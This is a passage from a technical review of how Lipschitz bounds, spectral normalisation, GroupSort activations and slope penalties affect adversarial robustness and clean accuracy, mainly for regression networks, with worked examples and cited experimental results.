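is never negative. Suppose the value entering unit 1 rises from 0 to 1, and the value entering unit 2 rises from −2 to 0. Then Δz₁ = 1, Δh₁ = 1, Δz₂ = 2 and Δh₂ = 0, so the product is 1 × (0 − 2) = −2. A bound that relies on these terms may be lower than the true constant. The version with one multiplier per unit is unaffected, and anyone using LipSDP for a certificate should check that the software uses that one.

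The original program also becomes slow for large networks, because it imposes one condition on a matrix that covers every layer. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) replaces this condition with a smaller one for each layer, and proves that doing so does not loosen the bound for fully connected networks. In the paper's scaling test, LipSDP could handle only one of the convolutional networks, and it took more than 5,000 times as long on that network as the new method.

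Their method bounded the Lipschitz constant of LeNet-5, a small convolutional digit classifier, at 201.5, compared with a product bound of 423.7. For an 18-layer residual network built from fully connected layers, it gave 7,265, compared with a product bound of 443,500, and took about a minute on a laptop. Two larger convolutional networks exceeded the available memory and had to be split into parts, which loosens the bound.

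All of these networks were classifiers, but the calculation does not depend on what the outputs mean. A tabular regression network with a few narrow layers should be easily small enough for it. The designer could train with looser caps, compute the semidefinite bound, and adjust the caps until that bound meets the target. The guarantee would be just as strong, because it needs only a valid upper bound, and the looser caps would allow steeper slopes.

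### Why normalised ReLU networks lose slope

The caps limit what the network can represent, however accurately its sensitivity is measured. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, explained those limits by following the gradient backwards through the network. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, no layer can lengthen the gradient, so the network can reach a slope of 1 at some input only if every layer preserves the gradient's length there. ReLU does this only if every unit that affects the output is active. A weight matrix with unequal singular values also shortens the gradient, unless the gradient lies along the direction the matrix stretches most.

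Suppose that a network's weight matrices all have spectral norms of at most 1 and that its activation function acts on each entry separately and never decreases, as with ReLU and tanh. If the network's slope has magnitude 1 almost everywhere, the network is provably linear. It therefore cannot represent even |x|, whose slope is 1 on the right and −1 on the left.

V shapes like this are common in regression. Electricity demand, for example, rises in both cold and hot weather. With one hidden layer, the steepest symmetric V that a ReLU network with norms of 1 can produce is |x|/2. Two hidden units compute the positive parts of x/√2 and −x/√2, and the last layer multiplies both by 1/√2 and adds them. More units cannot make the V steeper, because the slope can change by at most 1, the product of the two norms, and a V with slopes of −s and s requires a change of 2s. For a target of L, the steepest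 V has a slope of L/2. Extra layers allow a steeper V, but the theorem still rules out an exact fit.

Anil and colleagues measured the loss by training constrained networks to make the average outputs for two sets of points differ as much as possible. They chose the sets so that the best function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was cone-shaped and scored exactly 1. With 128 inputs, a ReLU network scored 0.51 with three layers and 0.60 with seven. With 512 inputs, the scores fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

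A similar test on real and generated images of digits compared spectral normalisation with weight matrices whose singular values are all 1. The three-layer ReLU network scored 0.95 with spectral normalisation and 1.40 with the other matrices. The highest possible score is unknown, but the best network of any kind scored 2.31, so the normalised ReLU network achieved at most 41% of the maximum.

These tests favour networks that reach the maximum slope almost everywhere, whereas a regression model has to reach it only where the true function is steepest. Anil and colleagues also ran a less demanding test, in which they trained digit classifiers with a slope limit of 10 and all singular values equal. The ReLU network's steepest slope over the training data was closer to 8. This gap of about a fifth is far smaller than those in Scaman and Virmaux's unconstrained networks, but it may be larger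 under ordinary spectral normalisation, which lets the smaller singular values shrink.

As Anil and colleagues lowered the limit, more units in the ReLU networks stayed active for most inputs. In the most extreme case, about 10% of units were active for every training example and so behaved linearly. In a regression model, this could make the predictions too linear as well as too flat.

### Orthonormal layers and sorting activations

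As a remedy, Anil and colleagues use orthonormal weight matrices, whose singular values are all 1, and replace the ReLU activation function with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group in ascending order. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient, but it is still nonlinear because the order depends on the input.

GroupSort with groups of two can represent |x| exactly using weight matrices with a spectral norm of 1. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, and GroupSort puts the smaller value first, giving −|x|/√2 and |x|/√2. The last layer multiplies these by −1/√2 and 1/√2 and adds the results to get |x|. The product bound is therefore 1, which is the Lipschitz constant of |x|. On the cone test with 128 inputs and seven layers, networks with groups of two scored 0.95, and those that sorted each whole layer scored 1.00.

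To keep a matrix A orthonormal during training, they repeatedly apply

A ← A · (I + ½(I − AᵀA))

where I is the identity matrix. Each round moves every singular value closer to 1, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. They ran two or three rounds at each training step and at least 15 at the end. This takes more computation than power iteration, especially for wide layers.

Layer widths matter too. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) points out that an orthonormal layer is guaranteed to preserve the gradient's length only if it has no more outputs than inputs. A layer that expands 4 measurements into 10 hidden values can still shorten the gradient. A narrowing layer preserves the gradient's length but discards some input directions, which partly answers the earlier objection that orthogonal matrices cannot dampen irrelevant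 directions.

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function within the Lipschitz limit, but the proof constrains the maximum norm of most weight matrices. It was not known whether the result also holds for spectral norms. Their experiments covered image classification and distances between distributions, so they do not show whether the method makes regression on real data more accurate. LipSSD, the object detector described earlier, does not show this either, because its box-coordinate outputs are unconstrained.

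### Penalising the slope near the data

Another way around the product bound is to measure the network's real slope at each training input. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, added a penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian to the training objective:

average over the training data of { prediction loss + (λ/2) · σ(J(x))² }

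Power iteration on the whole network, instead of on each weight matrix, estimates σ(J(x)), the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian at input x. For a regression model with one output, one backward pass gives this value exactly. Unlike the gradient regularisation that Nguyen and Raff tested, a penalty on σ(J(x)) does not vanish where the model fits a training point exactly. However, it also penalises slopes that the data justify.

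Roth and colleagues proved that this penalty is equivalent to a form of adversarial training in which the attack maximises the distance between the outputs on the original and perturbed inputs. The equivalence requires the network to be exactly linear across the whole attack budget around x. It also requires the attack's step size to tend to infinity, so that each step depends only on the latest gradient. They wrote the proof for classifiers, but the distance it uses is the fooling error, and the proof does not rely on the outputs being class scores, so it should hold equally well for regression.

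The experiments used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with each defence tuned to give the same accuracy on unperturbed images. The Jacobian penalty protected the networks as well as adversarial training did. The penalty on each layer's spectral norm barely changed the Jacobian's singular values and gave little protection.

The loose product bound may not be the only reason the layer penalty failed. The networks used batch normalisation, which can undo a reduction in the weights. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (Johansson, Engsner and colleagues, 2022) compared similar penalties under attack on a small image classifier without batch normalisation and found no clear winner. The two studies also differed in their data and tuning, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Neither study tested a fixed cap.

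Johansson and colleagues found that penalising the network's slope at each input gave better accuracy on clean data than penalising the layer-by-layer bound. To calculate the slope, they recorded which units were active at that input, then sent a vector forwards and backwards through the network with those units fixed and the constant terms removed. Accuracy on handwritten Japanese characters was 96.61% with the slope penalty, 95.72% with the layer penalty and 94.36% with no penalty. The differences on two other image datasets were smaller but in the same direction. This suggests that penalising a loose bound can give lower accuracy than penalising the slope itself, without adding protection, although none of the tasks was regression.

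Like ANSR, these penalties give no guarantee for new inputs. Roth and colleagues found that their method enlarged the regions around the data in which the network behaved linearly, but not those around random points far from the data.

### Convex training on regression data

The Lipschitz penalty of Yin and Lesage-Landry, by contrast, uses a bound that holds for all inputs and is tighter than the product bound. They minimise

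½ · (sum of squared errors) + β · ρ

where ρ is the square of the semidefinite bound. This problem is hard to solve because the weights of the two layers multiply each other. Their method fixes the output weights of the trained network it starts from, along with the record of which hidden units are active for each training example. If the multipliers are also fixed, the remaining problem is convex, so a solver can find its best solution. The method alternates between updating the multipliers and the hidden weights.

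The experiments used networks with 100 hidden units on four public regression datasets (servo, machine, solar and wine) and a synthetic function, with ten trials for each setup. The starting networks came from ordinary training, adversarial training or an earlier Lipschitz-penalty method. The attack was projected gradient descent, with perturbations limited to 0.1 or 0.2.

The new method had the lowest median squared error at both attack budgets and on clean data in eight combinations of dataset and starting network. These were all three starting networks on the machine data, two each on solar and wine, and one on servo. The study shows the errors under attack only in plots, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely.

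The paper reports average reductions in the training objective of 3.7% (solar) to 7.5% (machine) compared with the earlier Lipschitz-penalty method. The objective combines prediction error with the penalty, so these figures do not show how much either one fell. The result depended on keeping all the activity patterns of the starting network. When the researchers sampled only half of them, the objective was worse on every dataset, by 4% to 109% on average.

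The study did not include a spectrally normalised network, so its results do not show how much accuracy the tighter bound would preserve. To enforce a Lipschitz target L through that bound, a designer could set ρ to L² and minimise only the prediction error. The problem would remain convex, and a network that met the target at the start would continue to meet it. The method does not yet extend beyond shallow networks.

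## Evidence from classification, and whether it carries over

Researchers have tested limits on spectral norms far more often in image classifiers than in regression models. In several of the classifier tests, the limits made networks more resistant to attacks without reducing accuracy on clean images. This result may not carry over to regression, because a classifier's label depends only on which of its scores is highest, whereas a regression model's output is itself the prediction.

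### Normalisation combined with adversarial training

Layer-by-layer analysis of classifiers goes back to 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* gave an upper bound for each layer of AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier. In 2018, Farnia and colleagues capped the layers' spectral norms during training and measured the effect in 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method. The datasets were CIFAR-10, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). They used ordinary training for ten combinations and measured accuracy on clean images, then used adversarial training for the other 32 and measured accuracy under attack.

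The table shows selected results. The attack is projected gradient descent with 15 steps and a Euclidean budget of 5% of the average length of an image vector, or about 2.44 for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the accuracy without normalisation, then with it.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training, clean images | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 79%; 79% | 50%; 62% |
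| CIFAR-10 | Inception | 85%; 86% | 53%; 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 80%; 83% | 49%; 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two hidden layers | 51%; 56% | 35%; 48% |
| MNIST | Two hidden layers | 98%; 98% | 96%; 97% |
| SVHN | AlexNet | 93%; 93% | 78%; 81% |

Clean accuracy rose in four of the ten ordinary combinations and stayed the same in six. Accuracy under attack rose in 27 of the other 32 combinations and never fell. The largest gain was 17 percentage points.

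Farnia and colleagues chose the cap in a way that made a loss of accuracy unlikely. For each combination, they tried four to six values on 500 validation images, and one of the options was no cap. In three of the ten ordinary combinations, including SVHN, having no cap worked best, so the figures reported for those three "with normalisation" come from unconstrained networks. A designer who has to meet a fixed Lipschitz target can't remove the cap when it lowers accuracy.

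Much of the gain under attack came from less overfitting. Without spectral normalisation, the adversarially trained AlexNet classified 99% of the attacked training images correctly but only 50% of the attacked test images. With it, the figures were 92% and 62%. Other ways of reducing overfitting helped less. On attacked validation images, AlexNet scored 48% with none of these methods, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalisation.

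Spectral normalisation alone also made AlexNet more robust, but adversarial training alone worked better, and combining the two worked best. This fits the result of Roth and colleagues described earlier, since adversarial training limits the network's sensitivity near the training data, while spectral normalisation limits it for all inputs.

### Traffic signs and steering labels

Pan and Mishra proposed a faster way to compute the spectral-norm penalty for convolutional layers. It splits each two-dimensional kernel into two one-dimensional ones, approximating the kernel where an exact split is impossible. It then computes the singular values directly with a Fourier transform instead of using power iteration. On their larger network, a pass through the training data took 18.1 seconds, compared with 29.1 for power iteration and 14.5 with no penalty. This is 38% less time than power iteration,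 which is equivalent to the published 60% increase in speed.

The method was tested on two tasks. In the first, a 16-layer network sorted more than 50,000 images of German traffic signs into 43 classes. In the second, a small network used images from a car's camera to classify the next steering movement as "left", "right" or "center". The attack in the table is the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1.

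| Task | Test | No penalty | Penalty by power iteration | Fast penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Clean | 83.5% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Traffic signs | Attacked | 61.0% | 88.3% | 92.9% |
| Steering | Clean | 99.7% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| Steering | Attacked | 8.3% | 69.9% | 71.4% |

Three other attacks gave the same ranking on both tasks. However, Pan and Mishra re-split the images into training and test sets every 10 passes for traffic signs and every 50 for steering. Most images in a later test set had therefore already been used in training, so the accuracies probably overstate how well the networks handle new images. The comparison between methods is less affected, because all three networks had this advantage.

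The steering task shows how classification can miss changes in a predicted value. A steering angle is a real number, so predicting it directly would be regression, but the task uses three labels. An attack that moves the intended angle from 1 degree to 4 might leave the label at "center" and count as a failed attack. With a regression model, the same attack would produce a fooling error of 3 degrees.

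### Equal accuracy with very different bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compared two feedforward classifiers on CIFAR-10 that both labelled about 45% of clean images correctly. One had a product bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. When they attacked 2,000 test images with increasingly large Euclidean perturbation budgets, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy.

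These bounds measure the size of a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For a network with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, multiplying by √(10/3,072) converts them to Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435.

The researchers also trained the two networks differently. For the first, they used Muon, a recent optimiser whose weight updates have a known spectral norm, and a method that reduces the largest singular values while barely changing the small ones. For the second, they used the common optimiser AdamW with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. The comparison therefore shows that a network with a low bound can be equally accurate, but not how much spectral normalisation contributed.

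A separate comparison on CIFAR-10 is better evidence on that question. It trained a three-layer network with the Muon optimiser throughout and varied only how the weights were limited. Spectral normalisation and two methods of capping singular values came within one percentage point of the best accuracy reached with weight decay, and their Lipschitz bounds were lower.

On clean images, the constrained network in the attacked pair gave the correct class a lower probability, on average, than the other network did. This difference does not affect accuracy as long as the correct class still ranks first. In regression, a comparable change in the output would show up in the error on clean inputs.

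Newhouse and colleagues also trained language models, which classify in the sense that they choose the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed list. They gave their transformers finite bounds by limiting the size of the values entering each attention layer and changing how attention scales its scores. Accuracy dropped sharply at larger scale, where a model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text, and the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

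### How a classifier's guarantee depends on the gap

A classifier's safe radius, given earlier as the gap between its top two scores divided by L√2, follows from the limit on how far the scores can move. Suppose class a has the highest score at input x, and its score exceeds class b's by g. A perturbation δ changes the two scores by Δₐ and Δ_b. The label can change to b only if Δ_b − Δₐ is at least g.

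If the network has Lipschitz constant L, all the score changes together form a vector no longer than L‖δ‖. The worst case for the label is an equal fall in the top score and rise in the other, with no change elsewhere. If each changes by c, the vector has length c√2 and the gap closes by 2c, which is √2 times that length. Therefore

Δ_b − Δₐ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖

and the label cannot change as long as

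‖δ‖ < g / (L√2)

The runner-up has the smallest gap, so it sets the safe radius for the input. If L = 2 and the three scores are 4, 1 and 0, the gap is 3 and the radius is 3/2.83 ≈ 1.06. For a classifier with a single score whose sign gives the label, the radius is |f(x)|/L.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which this radius is larger than the attack budget. A weak attack can inflate the accuracy measured under that attack, but not certified accuracy. The bound of 0.87 for the constrained CIFAR-10 network isn't enough to calculate its certified accuracy, which also depends on the gaps. A gap of 1 gives that network a radius of 0.82. The other network, with its bound of 435, would need a gap of about 500 for the same radius.

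### Why a small constant costs a classifier nothing

Dividing all the scores by 10 in the three-score example gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The first class still has the highest score, so the label is the same. The gap falls from 3 to 0.3 and the Lipschitz constant L falls from 2 to 0.2, so the radius stays at 1.06. The network is exactly as accurate and as vulnerable as before, despite its smaller Lipschitz constant.

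Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this argument to reject the belief that Lipschitz limits make classifiers less accurate. Dividing the output of any network g by its finite Lipschitz constant L gives a network g/L with constant 1 and the same labels. Limiting the whole network's constant to 1 therefore still allows every labelling that an ordinary network could achieve.

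The same division shows that a small constant alone is little evidence of a classifier's robustness. Dividing the final scores of the transformer with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ by that number would reduce its bound to 1 without changing its predictions. But the gaps between the scores would shrink by the same factor, so the guarantee would remain useless.

Bounds on a classifier's error on new data also depend on the size of the Lipschitz constant relative to the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival. The bound in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) includes the product of the spectral norms divided by the margin, and the bound that Farnia and colleagues proved includes the same ratio. Dividing the scores by 10 divides both the product and the margin by 10, so the ratio doesn't change.

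The argument applies to a limit on the whole network, but not to separate limits on each layer. Dividing the scores scales down only the last layer. Newhouse and colleagues chose not to do this because they wanted low sensitivity at every layer. In a transformer, shrinking an inner layer can change what the next layer computes in ways that no later scaling can undo. This may explain why the model with a bound of 10 lost so much accuracy.

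### How the training loss hides the argument

Constrained classifiers often lose accuracy in practice. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of this drop to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy converts the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. An unconstrained network can keep reducing the loss, even after it labels every training example correctly, by widening the gaps between the correct class's score and the others. The constraint limits these gaps, so training may favour wide gaps on easy examples over correct labels on hard ones.

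The remedy is to multiply the scores by a constant τ inside the loss. Training a network with Lipschitz constant 1 and τ = 10 is equivalent to training one with Lipschitz constant 10 and τ = 1, so the designer can recover the lost flexibility without changing the stated limit. Béthune and colleagues expect accuracy to approach that of an unconstrained network when τ is large. When τ is small, training favours wide safety margins and the network makes more mistakes.

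With a suitable setting, a small constrained network reached 88.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 validation images, which is competitive for its size but is not certified accuracy. The network used orthogonal weight matrices and the GroupSort activation function, so this is not a result for ordinary spectral normalisation either. In another test, a constrained network learned randomly assigned labels for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, with 99.96% accuracy.

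Farnia and colleagues had found that normalised networks struggled to learn random labels. The two results are compatible if the cap in the earlier experiments acted mainly through the loss. With τ fixed at 1, low caps prevent the wide gaps that reduce cross-entropy. The networks and datasets also differed, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

In principle, a limit on L need not reduce a classifier's accuracy, but requiring a larger safe radius may. Béthune and colleagues show that, for a given set of labels, the largest possible safe radius at each input is its distance to the nearest point with a different label. A network can exceed this radius only by moving the boundary and mislabelling some inputs. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 showed this trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

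### When smaller norms did not help

A classifier does not become more robust if training shrinks its slopes and the gaps between its class scores by the same proportion. This could explain results that otherwise look like evidence against limiting spectral norms.

Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods that reduce the layers' norms. One of them, singular value clipping, reduces only the singular values above a limit, as in the last row of the earlier two-layer example. They then tested the networks with Auto Attack, a standard collection of strong attacks, using a maximum-norm budget of 1/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most one brightness level. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

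| Limit on singular values | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4%; 60.2% | 93.2%; 37.0% |
| 2.0 | 89.9%; 56.7% | 93.8%; 39.8% |
| 1.5 | 90.0%; 54.1% | 94.2%; 43.2% |
| 1.0 | 89.1%; 52.2% | 94.0%; 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 87.6%; 48.8% | 93.6%; 35.2% |

Each tighter limit made VGG-11 easier to attack. ResNet-18 gained from moderate limits but not from the tightest. Every limit reduced a third network's accuracy under attack. With budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, none of the methods gave meaningful protection. Adversarially trained networks had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks, although they were far more robust.

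Liang and Huang suggest that a network under a tight limit may have to give up flatness near the data to keep clean accuracy. Shrinking gaps are another possible reason, but Liang and Huang did not report the gaps, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Batch normalisation may also have counteracted the clipping in some of the networks.

They support their conclusion with two proofs. A network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of 0, because one layer can cancel what another does. A classifier can also be perfectly robust at every input that occurs in practice and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant, because it can be steep elsewhere. Both points hold for regression. A regression model that is flat near realistic inputs and steep far from them will have small fooling errors in use, whatever its global constant.

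The classification experiments are harder to carry over to regression. A classifier with a steep slope can still be robust if the gaps between its class scores are wide, but a regression model has no such gaps to offset a steep slope. A cap that lowers the slope at an input therefore reduces the fooling error there, even where the same change would not have made a classifier more robust.

Liang and Huang also argue that a global limit can hurt a classifier's accuracy, but their example is a regression problem. The function 1/x falls from 2 to 1 as x rises from 0.5 to 1. A model with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can change by at most 0.5 over that distance, so it must be wrong by at least 0.25 at one end. A classifier that only decides whether 1/x exceeds 1.5 could use the score 2/3 − x, which has a slope of −1 and always has the correct sign.

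### What changes when the output is the prediction

Béthune and colleagues accept this difference, writing that there is "an obvious lack of expressiveness for regression tasks" when the Lipschitz constant is limited to 1. Dividing a regression model's output by a constant makes its predictions wrong, as in the earlier house-price example. Multiplying the output by the same constant would correct them but also restore the original Lipschitz constant. Changing the units does not help either, because the tolerance shrinks along with the Lipschitz constant.

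Limiting a model's slope can force errors in regression that it would not force in classification. Suppose a delivery fee jumps from 0 to 10 euros at a weight of 5 kilograms. A classifier can decide whether a parcel incurs the fee using the score x − 5, where x is the weight. This score has a slope of 1 and gives the right label on both sides of the jump. A regression model that predicts the fee with a slope of at most 1 euro per kilogram will be wrong by about 5 euros or more on one side of the jump, whatever training loss is used.

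The loss of expressiveness depends on the target function, though. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to predict the distance from each of 160,000 pixels to the edge of a snowflake-shaped fractal. They used squared error, as in ordinary regression, and stopped when the mean absolute error fell below 1. The edge is jagged, but the distance to it never changes faster than the position does, so the true function stays within that limit. A regression model loses expressiveness only where the true function is steeper than L, or where the architecture can't reach the slope that L allows.

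The product bound also holds for regression, where the calculation doesn't involve a gap between class scores. A small L therefore guarantees a tight limit on how much a perturbation of a given size can change a regression model's output, though it doesn't measure the model's accuracy.

The methods of enforcement also carry over, because power iteration, caps and singular value clipping act on weight matrices, and a regression network has the same kind. Newhouse and colleagues found that Muon reaches a given accuracy with a smaller Lipschitz bound than AdamW. This may also hold for regression, but they tested only classifiers and language models.

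The reduction in overfitting probably carries over in part to regression. Béthune and colleagues prove that, as the training set grows, the training loss of a network with a fixed Lipschitz bound approaches its loss on new data. The proof is for classification but requires only that the loss be Lipschitz, as absolute error is, so a similar result should hold for regression with bounded inputs and outputs. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and a model can have similar losses on training and new data because it predicts both badly.

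The sizes of the gains in classification do not carry over to regression, because a modest reduction in slope can protect many labels at once. Suppose that all the gaps are 1 and an attack narrows each by 1.2, so that every label changes. If normalisation reduces the slopes by a fifth and leaves the original gaps unchanged, the attack narrows them by only 0.96 and no label changes. Accuracy under attack rises from 0 to 100%, whereas the same reduction in slope would cut a regression model's fooling error by only a fifth. The jump from 8.3% to 69.9% on the steering labels therefore can't be used to predict how much a penalty would help a model that outputs the angle.

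Undefended classifiers may also be easier to improve on than undefended regression models. Béthune and colleagues prove that driving cross-entropy to zero makes an unconstrained network's Lipschitz constant grow without limit. Over 25 passes through the training data, the spectral norm of their digit classifier's weights grew fivefold while validation accuracy stayed near 99%. Normalisation prevents this growth, which isn't needed to fit the labels. Squared error doesn't drive the same growth in a regression network, because a prediction that overshoots the true value increases the loss. A regression network can still become too steep by fitting noise, but less of its slope may be unnecessary.

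The claim that a limit has no cost fails for the same reason as the rescaling. A regression study therefore has to report clean error alongside the bound. One way to combine them is a counterpart of certified accuracy: the share of test inputs for which

|f(x) − y| + L·ε ≤ t

where t is the largest error the application can tolerate, assuming that the perturbation leaves the true value y unchanged. In the earlier air traffic example, L·ε was 2 minutes. If the largest tolerable error is 10 minutes, every flight with a clean error of up to 8 minutes counts as certified. Halving L would raise that allowance to 9 minutes, but a flight with a clean error of 7.5 minutes would lose its certification if the tighter limit raised that error by more than 1.5.

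## What the bound costs in accuracy on clean data

A regression model with a low Lipschitz constant cannot follow a true function that changes faster than the constant allows. Comparing two inputs gives the smallest error this can cause. Suppose the inputs are a distance D apart and their true values differ by G. If the model has Lipschitz constant L, its two predictions differ by at most L·D. Errors have to make up the rest of the gap, so the model is wrong about at least one of the inputs by

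(G − L·D) / 2

or more.

Suppose arrival times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and two flights whose standardised inputs are 0.5 apart land 30 minutes apart, or 1.5 standard deviations. With L = 2, the predictions can differ by at most 20 minutes, so at least one of them is wrong by 5 minutes or more. More data or longer training would not remove this error, but raising L to 3 would.

The true function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest upper bound on the ratio of output difference to input distance over all pairs of distinct inputs. If L, the bound on the model's Lipschitz constant, is below this value, the model must be wrong somewhere. Otherwise the bound forces no error, because the true function also satisfies it.

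Average error can obscure the error that the bound forces on a small share of flights. If the function is steeper than the bound allows only in a region that holds 1% of flights, and the error there rises by 5 minutes, the mean absolute error rises by just 3 seconds. A safety analyst may still care about those flights.

The formula applies to the network's real Lipschitz constant, which is usually below the target. One easily avoided cause of this gap is overestimating the constant of the sigmoid activation function. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* shows that this constant is 1/4, although some earlier work gave it as 1. If a network has two sigmoid layers and the designer counts each as 1, its real constant is at most a sixteenth of the target. The correct value allows the product of the layers' spectral norms to be 16 times larger with the same guarantee.

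### Capping one layer is ridge regression

A linear model with one output shows the trade-off exactly. It computes w·x, so its only weight matrix is the row w, and the spectral norm of w is its length. Training with a cap therefore means minimising the squared error while keeping the length of w at or below L. Ridge regression instead adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the squared error. Whenever the cap restricts the model, some value of λ gives the same weights, so the cap is ridge regression in constrained form. With several outputs, the two methods differ because ridge regression penalises all the singular values and the cap limits only the largest.

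Suppose that the inputs are independent and standard normal, the true weights have length 1, the noise has variance 0.01, and data are unlimited. The best weights under a cap of L ≤ 1 are then the true weights shrunk by a factor a = L. The clean squared error is

s² = (1 − a)² + 0.01

An attacker with a Euclidean budget of ε can move the output by ε·a, and does so in the direction of the existing error. An error of size |r| becomes |r| + ε·a. The errors are normally distributed, so the average of |r| is s·√(2/π), and the attacked squared error is

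s² + 2·ε·a·s·√(2/π) + ε²a²

| Budget ε | Factor a | Clean squared error | Fooling error | Attacked squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.340 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.015 | 0.465 | 0.322 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.050 | 0.4 | 0.353 |

A budget of 1 is very large here, since an attack of that size moves the unshrunk model's output by about one standard deviation. Halving the weights lowers the error under this attack, even though it makes the clean error 26 times larger. Setting the weights to zero (a = 0), which makes the output constant, also lowers the error under attack, but by less than halving them does.

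With a budget of 0.5, the attacked error is lowest at a shrinkage factor of about 0.93. At 0.8, the fooling error is a fifth lower than without shrinkage, but the attacked error has risen from 0.340 to 0.353. With a budget of 0.1, the best factor is about 0.99 and the attacked error falls by less than 1%, so a cap barely helps.

The fooling error is always lowest at L = 0, so the designer can't choose L by minimising it. The clean error is lowest at L = 1, the true function's Lipschitz constant. The attacked error is lowest at a value between the two that depends on the perturbation budget. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) proves that the attacked error in this kind of linear model is strongly convex in the weights, so it has a single minimum.

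### The best trade-off a linear model can reach

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) give these error formulas in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, where they ask how low the clean and attacked errors can be at the same time, even with unlimited data and computing power. They prove that the best compromises always shrink the true weights by a common factor. In this setting, no other way of choosing the weights can achieve a better compromise than capping the spectral norm.

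With a budget of 0.5, only factors from 0.93 to 1 are worth using. A factor of 0.8 gives higher error than 0.93 on both clean and attacked data, so it is a worse choice however the two errors are weighted.

Javanmard and colleagues assumed independent inputs, but their formula suggests that a cap remains optimal when normally distributed inputs are correlated. The attacked error depends only on the clean error and the length of w, and increases with both. For any given length, the cap gives the weights with the lowest clean error. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* describes a related 2021 proof by Xing and colleagues that ridge regression reaches the best possible rate of convergence in linear regression under Euclidean attacks, provided that the penalty depends on the size of the attack.

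With limited data, the weights contain estimation errors as well. Javanmard and colleagues analysed adversarial training in this case. They showed that finding the worst perturbation for every training row amounts to minimising the average of

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)²

Adversarial training penalises the length of the weight vector w, as ridge regression does. In calculations with noise as strong as the signal, its effect on clean error depended on the number of training rows per weight. With fewer rows than weights, moderate adversarial training lowered the clean error, and the benefit grew as the number of rows approached the number of weights. With more rows than weights, the benefit shrank as rows were added. With ten rows per weight, the clean error hardly changed at first, then rose as the training perturbations became larger. Simulations with 1,000 weights closely matched the theory.

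### When a cap lowers the clean error

A linear example shows why limiting the weights can improve predictions on clean data. Suppose there are 50 standard normal inputs and 100 training rows, the true weights have length 1, and the noise has variance 1. The weights fitted by ordinary least squares equal the true weights plus a random error whose squared length averages 50/49 ≈ 1.02. The average squared error on clean data is then 2.02, of which 1 is unavoidable noise. The error in the weights also makes them too long, typically about 1.42, so the model is steeper than the true function.

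Multiplying the fitted weights by b changes the avoidable part of the error to

(1 − b)² + 1.02·b²

The clean error is lowest at b ≈ 0.495, where it is 1.51, a quarter less than before. The typical length of the weights is then 0.70, below the true function's constant of 1. The limit adds some error, as the two-point formula requires, but removes more. If the noise variance were 0.01, the best factor would be 0.99 and the gain would be negligible. Training with the limit also changes the direction of the weights, so its exact figures would differ.

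The best L for clean data can therefore be lower than the true function's constant when data are few or noisy. This is consistent with the results of Gupta and colleagues, whose normalised networks had lower clean errors on most real datasets but higher ones on noise-free synthetic data.

Gouk and colleagues also treat the cap mainly as a way to reduce overfitting. Used alone, it performed about as well as the leading methods of the time, and combining it with them improved results further. A designer may therefore get some robustness from a cap that would be worth using even if no one attacked the model. The size of that benefit in regression is uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from classifiers.

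### Fitting noise without steep slopes

Networks with more parameters than training rows can often fit every training value, including the noise, and such a fit tends to be steep. If two rows are 0.1 apart and noise makes their values differ by 1, then by the two-point formula a model that fits both must have a slope of at least 10 between them.

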